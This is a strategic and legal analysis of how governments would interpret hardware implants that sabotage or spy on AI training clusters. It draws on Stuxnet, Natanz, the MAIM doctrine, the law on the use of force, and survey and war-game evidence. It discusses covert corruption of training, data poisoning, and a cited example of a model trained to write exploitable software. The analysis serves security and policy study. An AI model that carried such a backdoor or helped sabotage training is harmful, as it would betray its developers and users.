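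Even a trigger that recognised training would have trouble telling dangerous training from harmless training, because the arithmetic behind a model that reads medical scans can closely resemble the arithmetic behind one that picks out military targets. A saboteur can instead narrow the target partly by choosing where to put the implant. Only a few companies train the largest models, so an implant placed only in one of their clusters spares most hospitals and universities. A saboteur who alters a chip's design has to rely on the trigger alone, and an error in it could spoil the work of customers all over the world.

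The victim would have good reason to doubt that the implant was limited to training. Investigators might find a trigger in one board and not know whether other boards contained a different one, or whether the implant's owner could change it remotely. They would also need time to analyze it. Researchers took months to connect Stuxnet's trigger to centrifuges, and seven years passed between Guerrero-Saade's discovery of fast16 and the first public explanation. AI may now make this quicker, and SentinelOne has turned the fast16 investigation into a test of whether AI models can do such an analysis on their own.

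### Why a narrow target can look both restrained and hostile

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme while harming as few people as possible might well choose an implant that affected only training. A blackout in winter puts lives at risk, but NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, described Stuxnet as extremely precise and said it never endangered human lives or the environment.

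But the same precision makes a harmless explanation hard to believe. When American officials accused China over Volt Typhoon, Chinese agencies could blame a criminal gang, because criminals do break into utilities. A gang would gain little from secretly making an AI model worse, since it can't demand a ransom for damage the victim doesn't know about. A defect is still possible, because some faulty chips give wrong answers only in certain calculations, but investigators can rule it out if they find an added part that checks for training before it acts. A commercial competitor might still want to hold the company back, but few could arrange such an operation without a state's help.

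The victim has little reason to credit the saboteur with restraint, because a narrow trigger also helps keep sabotage secret. A tool that rarely acts gives defenders few chances to notice it. Stuxnet did its damage gradually so that engineers couldn't work out the cause, and fast16 didn't install itself on computers that had certain security products. Investigators can't tell from the trigger alone whether its designer wanted to protect bystanders or avoid being caught.

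Discovery can also spread the harm beyond the original target. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever their equipment failed, according to Zero Day. An AI company that found an implant in one cluster might distrust its other clusters, and its customers might distrust its models.

### Spies who want the same cluster

Spies would often choose the same cluster as saboteurs, because only a few companies have model weights that a rival state would badly want. The Soviet bugs in the Moscow embassy were very narrowly placed, and they were plainly for espionage. An implant found only in a leading company's training cluster therefore shows that the intruder cared about that company, but does little to show whether the aim was theft or sabotage.

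A trigger that responds only to training is somewhat better evidence of sabotage. Finished weights are also present on the machines that serve users, so a thief who wanted only the weights would miss many chances to copy them by ignoring inference. But a spy might also want to know how the company trains its models or what data it uses, and could learn that only during training. An implant that activated during training to copy the settings would have the same trigger as one that corrupted the results.

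Theft and sabotage differ in whether the implant copies information or corrupts it. A hijacked management controller could do either, so finding one in a training cluster would be consistent with both. The victim would learn little about the attacker's purpose from how carefully they had chosen the cluster.

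## Would a training-only implant be read as a preventive attack?

Suppose technicians find an implant that interferes only with training. There is a simple argument that their government would read it as a preventive attack:

1. The implant disrupts training and doesn't collect information, so it isn't for espionage.
2. Disrupting training is of little use in a war that has already begun, so it isn't wartime preparation.
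3. Its main benefit is therefore to delay a capability that the victim doesn't yet have.
4. The victim can see all of this, and so concludes that the implant is a preventive attack.

The argument works by elimination, so it is reliable only if it covers every possibility. It omits the possibility that the implant is a threat held in reserve, which fits the same evidence.

### Sabotage of training in *Superintelligence Strategy*

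*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known published case for expecting such sabotage, treats it as prevention. It argues that a great power would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

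"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible measures on an escalation ladder. Spying is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. Then come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A training-only implant would count as covert sabotage.

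Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such sabotage to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". Training is so unpredictable that the victim may blame a poor result on bad luck. That is plausible while the implant stays hidden, but the victim will no longer blame bad luck once a technician has found it.

There is some reason to expect a mild reaction even then. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with accepted behaviour. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Spoiling one model would do far less damage than such an attack, though a saboteur couldn't be sure how seriously Washington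 would take it.

Most people would count the theft of model weights as spying. But a reader defending the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model narrows the gap between two countries, so it is arguably an attack on the leader's project. Officials who accepted this could read an implant that only copies weights as an attempt to hold their country back. In practice, most would probably still call it espionage, because the victim's own model works as well as before.

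### Unclear limits, poor visibility and uncertain attribution

Critics of MAIM have mostly asked whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone, but their objections also bear on how a victim would interpret actual sabotage.

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which a rival would have to act. Hendrycks has suggested the point when a developer sets thousands of AIs to doing fully automated AI research. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting until then would leave very little time to react, and that AI research is being automated gradually. Delaney counters in a review that Russia is still deterred even though it doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down.

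Uncertainty about a rival's limits may well deter, but it doesn't help a victim interpret a strange component. If the rival had publicly objected to training runs above a certain size, and the implant activated only above that size, officials could connect the device to the objection. Without a stated limit, they would have to guess what the rival feared.

The rival may also have acted on a mistaken fear about what the cluster was doing, while the victim judges the rival's motive by what the cluster was really doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotaged the chips as a preventive measure, Chinese officials would know that there had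 been nothing to prevent and might look for another motive, such as damaging a commercial competitor.

How officials read the implant also depends on which state they blame, because prevention makes sense only for a state that fears the victim's AI. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated White House meeting about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. Imitating code would help an attacker less if they had to get a physical part onto a board, but officials who suspected the wrong country could still assume the attacker shared that country's fears.

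Even if both governments agreed that an implant was preventive, they might disagree about who was the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, answers critics by calling such threats self-defence against a rival seeking total dominance. In another RAND paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers agreed restraint by both sides to threats of preventive war.

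### Devices that both collect and disrupt

Investigators will find it hard to prove that an implant collects nothing, as the typewriter bugs in the Moscow embassy showed. Many of the most likely implants, such as a hijacked management controller, can both collect data and interfere with training.

A saboteur may also want to know whether the cluster has started a large training run and whether the last attempt at damage worked. The developers of fast16 apparently received fresh intelligence when their targets changed software. A channel for sending data out therefore doesn't rule out sabotage, and investigators should ask how much it can carry. At a thousand bytes per second, sending one terabyte of model weights would take about 32 years, while a message that a run had begun would take less than a second. A channel that slow would suit a saboteur, or a spy who didn't want the whole model.

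Some spying on AI companies may be part of a policy of prevention. A government that intends to stop a dangerous project has to know how far the project has got, and AI Frontiers' article on observability notes the fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. An implant that reported only the size of each training run would be espionage by any ordinary definition, but its owner might be using it to decide when to attack.

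### What AI does in a war

Armed forces mostly use models that have already been trained. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. These uses all involve running trained models (inference), so an implant that acted only during training would not have disrupted them.

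A long war is different, because a country could begin training a model when the war started and be using it before the war ended. Iran first struck data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 and was still striking them on 21 July, a period longer than many training runs. Armies may also need to retrain smaller models when an enemy changes its equipment or tactics, but that can take only days, and a device that responded only to very large jobs would not affect it.

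A state that expected a war in, say, 2028 might also sabotage its rival's training in 2027 so that the rival would have worse models when the fighting started. This would be a preventive attack, but officials would have good reason to also call it preparation for war. An attacker might want training to succeed, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example of a coding model that writes exploitable software.

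The claim that disrupting training has little wartime use is sound for a short war but doubtful for a long one. Officials who expected a conflict over Taiwan to last weeks would find the claim more convincing than those who expected it to last years.

### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and RUSI says that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, including one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in one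 of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

Iran gave military reasons for the attacks. Its Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site in March to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. After the July attack, Iran said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these buildings for military work. Researchers at Just Security, quoted by NDTV, noted that American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on defence bases, and they knew of no exception for the Gulf. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggested that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington. RUSI's explanations include scaring off investors and making ordinary people feel the effects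 of the war, and it says Iran may have wanted several of these effects at once.

Iran announced these attacks and gave reasons for them, but analysts still can't say with confidence what they were for. Officials who have only a hardware component, with no statement from whoever planted it, will know much less.

None of Iran's stated reasons concerned training. A state that wants to deprive an enemy of AI during a war will usually try to disable the whole data centre, since that also stops the finished models the enemy is using to fight. A device that left those models running would be a strange choice. China could not fire missiles at data centres in the American mainland without risking a nuclear war, so it would have more reason than Iran to rely on hidden access. Even so, access that could stop all of a cluster's work would be more useful to it in a war than access that could stop only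 training. This is the best reason to think that a truly training-only device is not wartime preparation.

### What a delay is worth

If the purpose is delay, officials will ask whether the delay an implant could cause would be worth the risk to anyone. Even destroying chips may cause less delay than one would expect. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it but leaves the chip factories alone. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the stock after *t* years is (2^*t* − 0.5) times what it was before the attack. It reaches twice the original level after about 16 months instead of 12, a delay of about four months. Destroying 90% of the chips would cause a delay of a little over six months. The delays are this short because the chips that arrive in the following year equal the entire original stock. An attack on the factories could cause a much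 longer delay.

An implant that corrupts training destroys no chips. MIRI notes that developers follow a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. If they notice the sabotage after two weeks, they lose those two weeks plus the time they spend looking for the cause, but they might lose three months if they notice it only at the end of a three-month run. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly.

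A three-month delay could still matter a great deal. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, so the delay would halve the American lead. It would matter most if the leader was about to gain a lasting military advantage, and least if the two countries would reach the same point within a year of each other anyway.

But a rival that could get an implant into a leading cluster might gain more by stealing the model. Theft could close most of the gap at once, and the victim might never notice. Delaney's review makes the related point that China may see no need for sabotage if it expects to keep copying American advances. So there is good reason to treat espionage as the most likely explanation for an implant until the evidence rules it out.

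The owner of a sabotage implant can probably use it only a few times before the victim finds it. A patient owner would save it for the training run that mattered most. A device meant for a preventive attack could therefore sit idle for years, as access meant for a war does. Officials can't tell from its inactivity which purpose it serves.

### What the victim can work out

The argument assumes that investigators learn what the implant does, but they may not. A component that waits for a remote command may reveal very little in a laboratory. Investigators may also have only a damaged part, and fast16 took years to explain even with a complete copy of the code. A government may have to respond long before investigators understand the implant.

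In the meantime, officials have to rely on the rival's past operations, which are unlikely to include any known sabotage of AI training. They will therefore tend to conclude that the device was meant for espionage or wartime preparation, even if its purpose was preventive.

To read the implant as a preventive attack, officials must also believe that the rival takes AI seriously enough to sabotage it. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An American official who thinks Beijing is sceptical may doubt that it would risk a confrontation to delay a language model. Another official, who thinks the next model could decide the balance of power, will assume that Beijing thinks so too. The two could therefore disagree about the device's purpose even after reading the same laboratory report.

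### A threat in place of an attack

An implant that can spoil training could also serve as a threat while it sits idle. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. A false claim would take almost no effort and would be hard to disprove, because a company that searched its cluster and found nothing could not be sure it had looked everywhere. Finding one real implant would make later claims much more believable.

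Threats against data centres have so far been public and physical. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) says data centres "can be held hostage", and Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region it planned to strike. Anyone on the list knew who was threatening them. But the owner of a secret implant has made no threat until they tell the victim something about it.

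The absence of any message is therefore only weak evidence against a held threat. The owner may be waiting for a dispute in which the threat would be useful. Or it may have sent a message that only a few senior officials know about, in which case the investigators could be missing the most important fact.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the clues combine. Suppose officials in the hypothetical country know only that technicians have found an implant in an AI cluster. They give espionage a probability of 70%, wartime preparation 20%, and an attempt to slow the AI programme 10%. The 10% covers both a preventive attack and a held threat.

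Investigators then report that the implant has no channel for collecting information and that it acts only on large training jobs. The officials estimate how likely each finding would be under each explanation:

| | Espionage | Wartime preparation | Slowing the AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of finding no collection channel | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
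| Chance of acting only on large training jobs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.0035 | 0.012 | 0.048 |

A spy nearly always needs some way to get information out, and the 5% allows for a channel that investigators missed. A saboteur might or might not want one. Dividing each product by their total, 0.0635, gives about 6% for espionage, 19% for wartime preparation and 76% for slowing the AI programme. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

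If investigators find a collection channel and everything else stays the same, the chances in the second row become 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40. The probability of espionage then rises to about 62%, while the probability of wartime preparation falls to 8% and that of slowing the AI programme falls to 30%.

The answer reverses because the channel is 12 times as likely to be absent if the goal was to slow the programme as it is if the goal was to spy. The channel is about 2.4 times as likely to be present if the goal was to spy, and spying was already much more likely before the channel was considered.

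Each clue is much weaker without the other. If investigators knew only that the device had no channel, wartime preparation would be the most likely explanation, at about 56%. If they knew only that it responded to large training jobs, slowing the programme would be only slightly more likely than espionage, at 47% to 41%. Officials who hear only one of these findings could easily reach a different conclusion from those who hear both.

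The starting probabilities matter less than one might expect when both clues point the same way. If officials began with 90% for espionage, 8% for wartime preparation and only 2% for slowing the programme, the two clues would still raise the probability of slowing the programme to about 51%. If they kept espionage and wartime preparation in the original ratio of seven to two, slowing the programme would end up more likely than not if it started above about 3.5%. With a collection channel, it would have to start above about 21%.

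Officials could read the device differently in a crisis. Suppose the two countries are close to war, and officials initially put the probability of espionage at 20%, wartime preparation at 75% and slowing the programme at 5%. After considering the same two clues, they would put wartime preparation at about 64% and slowing the programme at 34%. They would then probably treat the device as part of the coming war, even though a training-only device would be of little use in it.

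The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent, but they may not be. Investigators who misunderstood a spying device badly enough to miss its channel might well misunderstand its trigger too. If missing the channel raised their chance of misreading the trigger from 10% to 50%, the probability that the implant was meant for espionage would be about 23% instead of 6%, and the probability that it was meant to slow the programme would be 62%.

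The 76% is the combined probability of a preventive attack and a held threat. If officials thought the two equally likely, each would have a probability of only about 38%. They could be fairly sure that somebody wanted to slow their AI programme and still not know whether that person meant to use the device or bargain with it.

### Four changes to one discovery

Technicians might find, in peacetime, a device that corrupts only large training jobs, cannot send information out, and has done no detectable damage. No foreign government has mentioned it. Officials would have good reason to think that somebody wanted to slow their AI programme, but they couldn't tell whether the device was a preventive attack that hadn't begun or a threat held in reserve.

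If the device has already spoiled a training run and engineers have traced the fault to the suspect boards, a preventive attack becomes the best reading. Someone preparing for war would be very unlikely to use up the access in peacetime, and a spy would have had no reason to do the damage. Whoever planted the device might have meant the damage as a demonstration to support a threat, but then the victim should have received a demand.

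**A rival's diplomat makes a demand.** At a private meeting, the diplomat asks the government to stop training models above a certain size and hints that the rival could force it to stop. The device is the same, but officials would now read it as a threat held in reserve. They should still check whether the diplomat knew about this device, because the rival might have been bluffing and the implant that technicians found might belong to another state.

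**The device also corrupts finished models.** It can interfere with intelligence analysis and targeting, so it would be useful on the first day of a war. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a device that has no collection channel and isn't limited to training has about a 71% probability of being wartime preparation, 21% of being espionage and 8% of being an attempt to slow the AI programme. Officials would read it much as they read Volt Typhoon's access to the grid.

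**If the device can send information out,** espionage becomes the most likely reading, at about 62% using the same numbers. That figure assumes a spy could make good use of the channel. If the channel is too slow to copy a model, and investigators find that it reports only when a run has started, the device looks much more like a tool for sabotage.

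## What law permits and how victims have responded

A government that reads an implant as a preventive attack may still do very little in response. It has to consider what international law allows and whether retaliating would leave it better off than repairing the damage and saying nothing.

### From espionage to armed attack

International law has no general rule against peacetime espionage. Countries punish spies under their own criminal laws. A government that finds a foreign listening device usually responds with steps it could lawfully take at any time, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions.

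A state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another state over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. The victim may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop, as long as they do not involve force. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself, so they are risky when the origin of an implant is uncertain.

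The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, unless the other state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state is defending itself. Self-defence requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

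The law classifies an operation mostly by what it does to the victim, whereas reading an operation means judging why somebody did it. Bombing a data centre and secretly spoiling a training run can both be preventive attacks, but only the bombing would clearly be an armed attack. Similarly, unused access to a power grid is legally close to espionage, even if officials are certain it is meant for a war.

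### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

In *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by cyber means. They summarised their chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, and stress that they are not recommending such sabotage. They looked mainly at data poisoning, which is corrupting the data a model learns from.

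One legal analysis concludes that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases it isn't a prohibited intervention either, so countermeasures are normally ruled out too. American sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in its own right.

Corn and Jensen think that poisoning China's data could often be lawful. They consider it unlikely to amount to force, and they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage, or espionage, unlawful in itself. The main obstacle is the ban on intervention, because it might be coercion if the United States corrupted the data to dictate what China does or to deprive it of a choice that the law protects. They would judge each case separately, since there is very little state practice to go on.

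The same law would apply if China sabotaged an American company's training. If Corn and Jensen are right, China couldn't justify the sabotage as self-defence, but the United States usually couldn't lawfully respond with force.

Their conclusion about self-defence also weakens some MAIM supporters' argument that threatening a rival's superintelligence project is self-defence. A state whose AI might dominate others in three years is not about to attack them. Supporters could reply that a superintelligent rival might disarm its opponents before they could respond, so waiting until an attack is imminent would leave it too late. That is a serious reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the present law allows such threats.

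The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would change the rules among its members. It provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to develop superintelligence, with narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. It argues that stating this openly makes the deterrent clearer and helps prevent misuse. Members could be said to have consented in advance, but non-members would not have, and the UN Charter takes precedence over any treaty that conflicts with it.

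### From poisoned data to tampered chips

An implant that only corrupts calculations does much the same harm as poisoned data, because both leave the victim with a delay or a worse model. Corn and Jensen's reasoning about force should therefore apply to it too. That reasoning applies less well to an implant that burns out chips. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it wrecked equipment, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has formally made that claim.

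Some governments might treat a cyber operation as a use of force even if it causes no physical damage. In 2019 the Dutch government said it could not rule this out for operations with very serious financial or economic effects. A ruined training run that cost a company several hundred million dollars might not meet that standard, but a flaw in every chip of a given model could.

A saboteur can poison data by posting false material on public websites and waiting for the developer to collect it, whereas an implant puts an altered part inside the victim's own machines. Some governments hold that tampering with computers on their territory violates their sovereignty even without coercion, though Britain doesn't recognise a separate rule like this for cyberspace. A government that recognises such a rule would have a stronger complaint about an implant than about poisoned data. If the tampering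 took place in a factory or warehouse abroad, the country where it happened might have a complaint too.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion also covers only "carefully crafted" operations. A saboteur who altered a chip's design for every customer would find it harder to argue that the operation was precise enough to break no rule.

A threat of sabotage might be easier to condemn as unlawful intervention than sabotage that has already happened, even if the threat has caused no damage. Once the threat is attached to a demand, the coercion is explicit. A saboteur who secretly makes a model worse has demanded nothing, so a lawyer would have to argue that the victim lost a choice without knowing it.

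### Two UN norms and the status of data centres

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. Under another, they should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions in technology.

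The supply-chain norm describes a hardware implant almost exactly, and it applies whatever the tampered machine is used for. But governments are mostly expected only to make an effort, and the norm doesn't distinguish theft from sabotage. Both the Soviet typewriter bugs and a circuit that ruins a training run count as hidden functions. The infrastructure norm does make the distinction, because it covers damage but not eavesdropping. It applies to an AI cluster only if the cluster counts as critical infrastructure, which each state decides for itself.

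Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which the government says puts them on an equal footing with water, energy and the emergency services. The designation did not include minimum security requirements, which ministers proposed to add through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later in 2026 and most duties to begin only after further regulations. The European Union treats companies that provide data-centre services as "critical entities", according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm.

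The United States had not made AI a critical infrastructure sector as of August 2026, when *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, urged the president to do so. ARI wants the sector to include data centres, chip factories and the companies that develop models. A 2001 American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health.

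Inference meets that test more easily than training does. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without a person directing each step, and warns that losing the data centres behind them could interrupt vital national functions. An implant that interfered only with training would leave these services running. The UN norm protects services that the public already receives. A government could still argue that it depends on having the next model, but that is a claim about future security.

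Britain avoids this problem by designating the buildings as critical infrastructure, whatever work is done in them. If technicians found the same training-only implant in London and in Virginia, the British government could more easily call it tampering with critical infrastructure than the American government could. Neither government could point to a binding rule, because the norms are voluntary.

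### The explosions at Natanz

Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a state discovering repeated sabotage of something it was trying to build. In July 2020, about a decade after Stuxnet, an explosion at Natanz destroyed roughly three-quarters of a new plant for assembling advanced centrifuges, and Iran blamed Israel.

On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz, which held about 7,000 centrifuges. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, written days later, describes how accounts of the explosion changed. Israeli media first reported a cyberattack, but an intelligence source told the New York Times that somebody had smuggled a bomb into the plant and set it off remotely. Iranian officials first said there was no damage but later admitted that some centrifuges had been hit.

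The bomb disabled both the main and the emergency electricity supply. Albright, the nuclear analyst, thought the saboteurs' real target was the centrifuges. Engineers have to slow these machines in stages, and they can shake themselves to pieces if the power suddenly fails. The saboteurs probably meant to wreck the plant's equipment, although the blackout looked like an attempt to halt the plant for a few days.

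After years of sabotage and assassinations, Iranian officials already knew what to expect from Israel, and they quickly decided who was behind the attack and why. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, blamed Israel and called the attack "nuclear terrorism". American and Israeli sources told reporters that Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, was responsible, while the White House denied any American involvement.

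Later that year Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Mossad, came close to acknowledging both attacks in a television interview, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. The programme said that a saboteur had supplied the marble foundations on which the centrifuges stood, and that the foundations contained a large quantity of explosives.

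In January 2025 Zarif, by then a vice-president, became the first senior Iranian official to confirm the method, saying that Iran's atomic energy organisation had bought a centrifuge platform in which the Israelis had hidden explosives. He blamed sanctions for Iran's reliance on dealers, whom Israel could infiltrate. Zarif had a political reason to say this, because Iran's government was trying to explain its difficulties to an unhappy public. He gave no further details and did not say which explosion, if either, the platform had caused.

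Iran could hardly hide the explosions, but it kept quiet for years about how the explosives got in. An AI company that found an implant would have even less to explain to the public, because there would have been no explosion. Its government could study the device and respond privately or not at all.

### What the sabotage delayed and what it provoked

News reports said the April 2021 attack had set Iran's enrichment back by nine months. Olli Heinonen, a former senior UN nuclear inspector, told Zero Day that replacing the destroyed electrical equipment and centrifuges would not take that long, but that clearing metal dust and fragments from the pipes connecting the machines would be slow. He thought Iran could recover sooner by abandoning the damaged machines and installing a newer model, which would take about six months.

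The newer centrifuges were about four times as powerful as the old ones, so 1,500 of them could do the work of 6,000. Heinonen estimated that Iran could regain its previous capacity with them by the end of the summer. Zarif boasted that Natanz would be "stronger than ever".

Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20%, and international inspectors confirmed within the week that it had started. Weapons need about 90%. The sabotage reduced Iran's enrichment capacity for some months, and Iran responded by enriching some of its uranium much closer to the level a bomb needs.

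Iran described the increase to 60% enrichment as a response to the attack, but it had other reasons too. Talks had just begun in Vienna to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, and uranium enriched to a higher level gave Iran leverage. Its parliament had ordered the earlier increase to 20% in December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. Iran might have reached 60% without the explosion, but probably later.

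Iran also promised revenge. Zero Day notes that cyberattacks on Israel's water supply followed the July 2020 sabotage. But Iran did not start a war over either explosion, and it kept negotiating in Vienna. A government can be certain that an attack was preventive, condemn it as terrorism, and still respond mainly by speeding up the work the attacker wanted to stop.

By January 2025 Iran was enriching uranium closer to weapons grade than ever before, and its stockpile was growing. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. The sabotage may have bought time for diplomacy, but Israel still saw a need for open force.

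### Surveys on retaliation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks that did the same harm by different means. They surveyed about 1,000 people, according to The Washington Post. When a cyberattack had killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported air strikes in return, according to a summary in Good Authority. Support rose to 55% for an attack with conventional weapons and 62% for a nuclear attack. People seem to care about the means of an attack as well as its consequences.

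An implant is hard to place on that scale because it is a physical object that somebody planted, like a bomb, but it does its harm through computing. An implant that affected only training would kill nobody, so support for air strikes would presumably be far below 42%.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, offer a different explanation. Their survey experiment varied the means of an attack, the harm it did, how long it took to discover and how certain officials were about who was responsible. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the harm, but it fell most when the attack was covert, meaning the victim discovered it late or wasn't sure who had done it. This was true of physical attacks too. If secrecy matters more than the means, it makes little difference whether people think of an implant as hardware or hacking. Technicians would probably find it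 late and struggle to trace it, and both would lower public support for retaliation.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,025 Americans. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation when officials were less certain who was responsible, and this uncertainty reduced support more when the suspect was an ally. An American public that already distrusts Chinese circuit boards might therefore accept weaker evidence against China than against an ally such as France.

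Denying an attack may help the attacker even when the denial is implausible. *Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments in which Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence of who was responsible, but some read that the attacker admitted it and others that the attacker denied it. Those who read a denial were less inclined to escalate. The result is not settled, because an earlier study found no such effect, but it suggests one reason for China to keep denying Volt Typhoon.

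Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that deniability may make escalation more likely but milder, an idea they explored in an experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy. A government that can deny its response might be quicker to order one. After finding an implant, it might sabotage the rival's cluster instead of publicly accusing the rival.

All of these respondents were American. They also read short descriptions of what had happened, whereas officials examining a strange component in a laboratory might not know that for months.

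### War games without an implant

In some war games, officials and military experts have been even more restrained than the public. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examines six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 players. The American side suffered large cyberattacks in every game, and the organisers told it who was responsible, but it never retaliated for the attacks. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

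Schneider wondered whether this was unique to the United States, which is strong enough to absorb a cyberattack and has other ways to punish an opponent. Cyberattacks may also not provoke the fear and anger that explosions do. The games couldn't show which explanation was right. In one game, an unusually bold leader used cyberattacks early and followed them with a large conventional offensive, so the person in charge may matter a great deal.

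In a later wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players managed a crisis in which cyber operations could affect nuclear weapons. Players who feared that their own weapons were vulnerable did not rush to use them. The greater risk came from players who became overconfident in their access to the enemy's systems. The owner of an implant might likewise take more risks in a dispute than a victim who had just found one.

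Threats of retaliation might prevent some sabotage, but players in one study rarely made them. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players, who chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change their minds. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. But players threatened retaliation much less often when they expected a cyber operation, apparently because they thought such operations were inevitable. This result gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal that AI powers make the escalation ladder clear in advance.

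Several recent exercises deal with AI, but no public one appears to ask players how they would respond to an implant in a training cluster. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is evidence about who might attack, but it is little help in predicting how the victim would respond.

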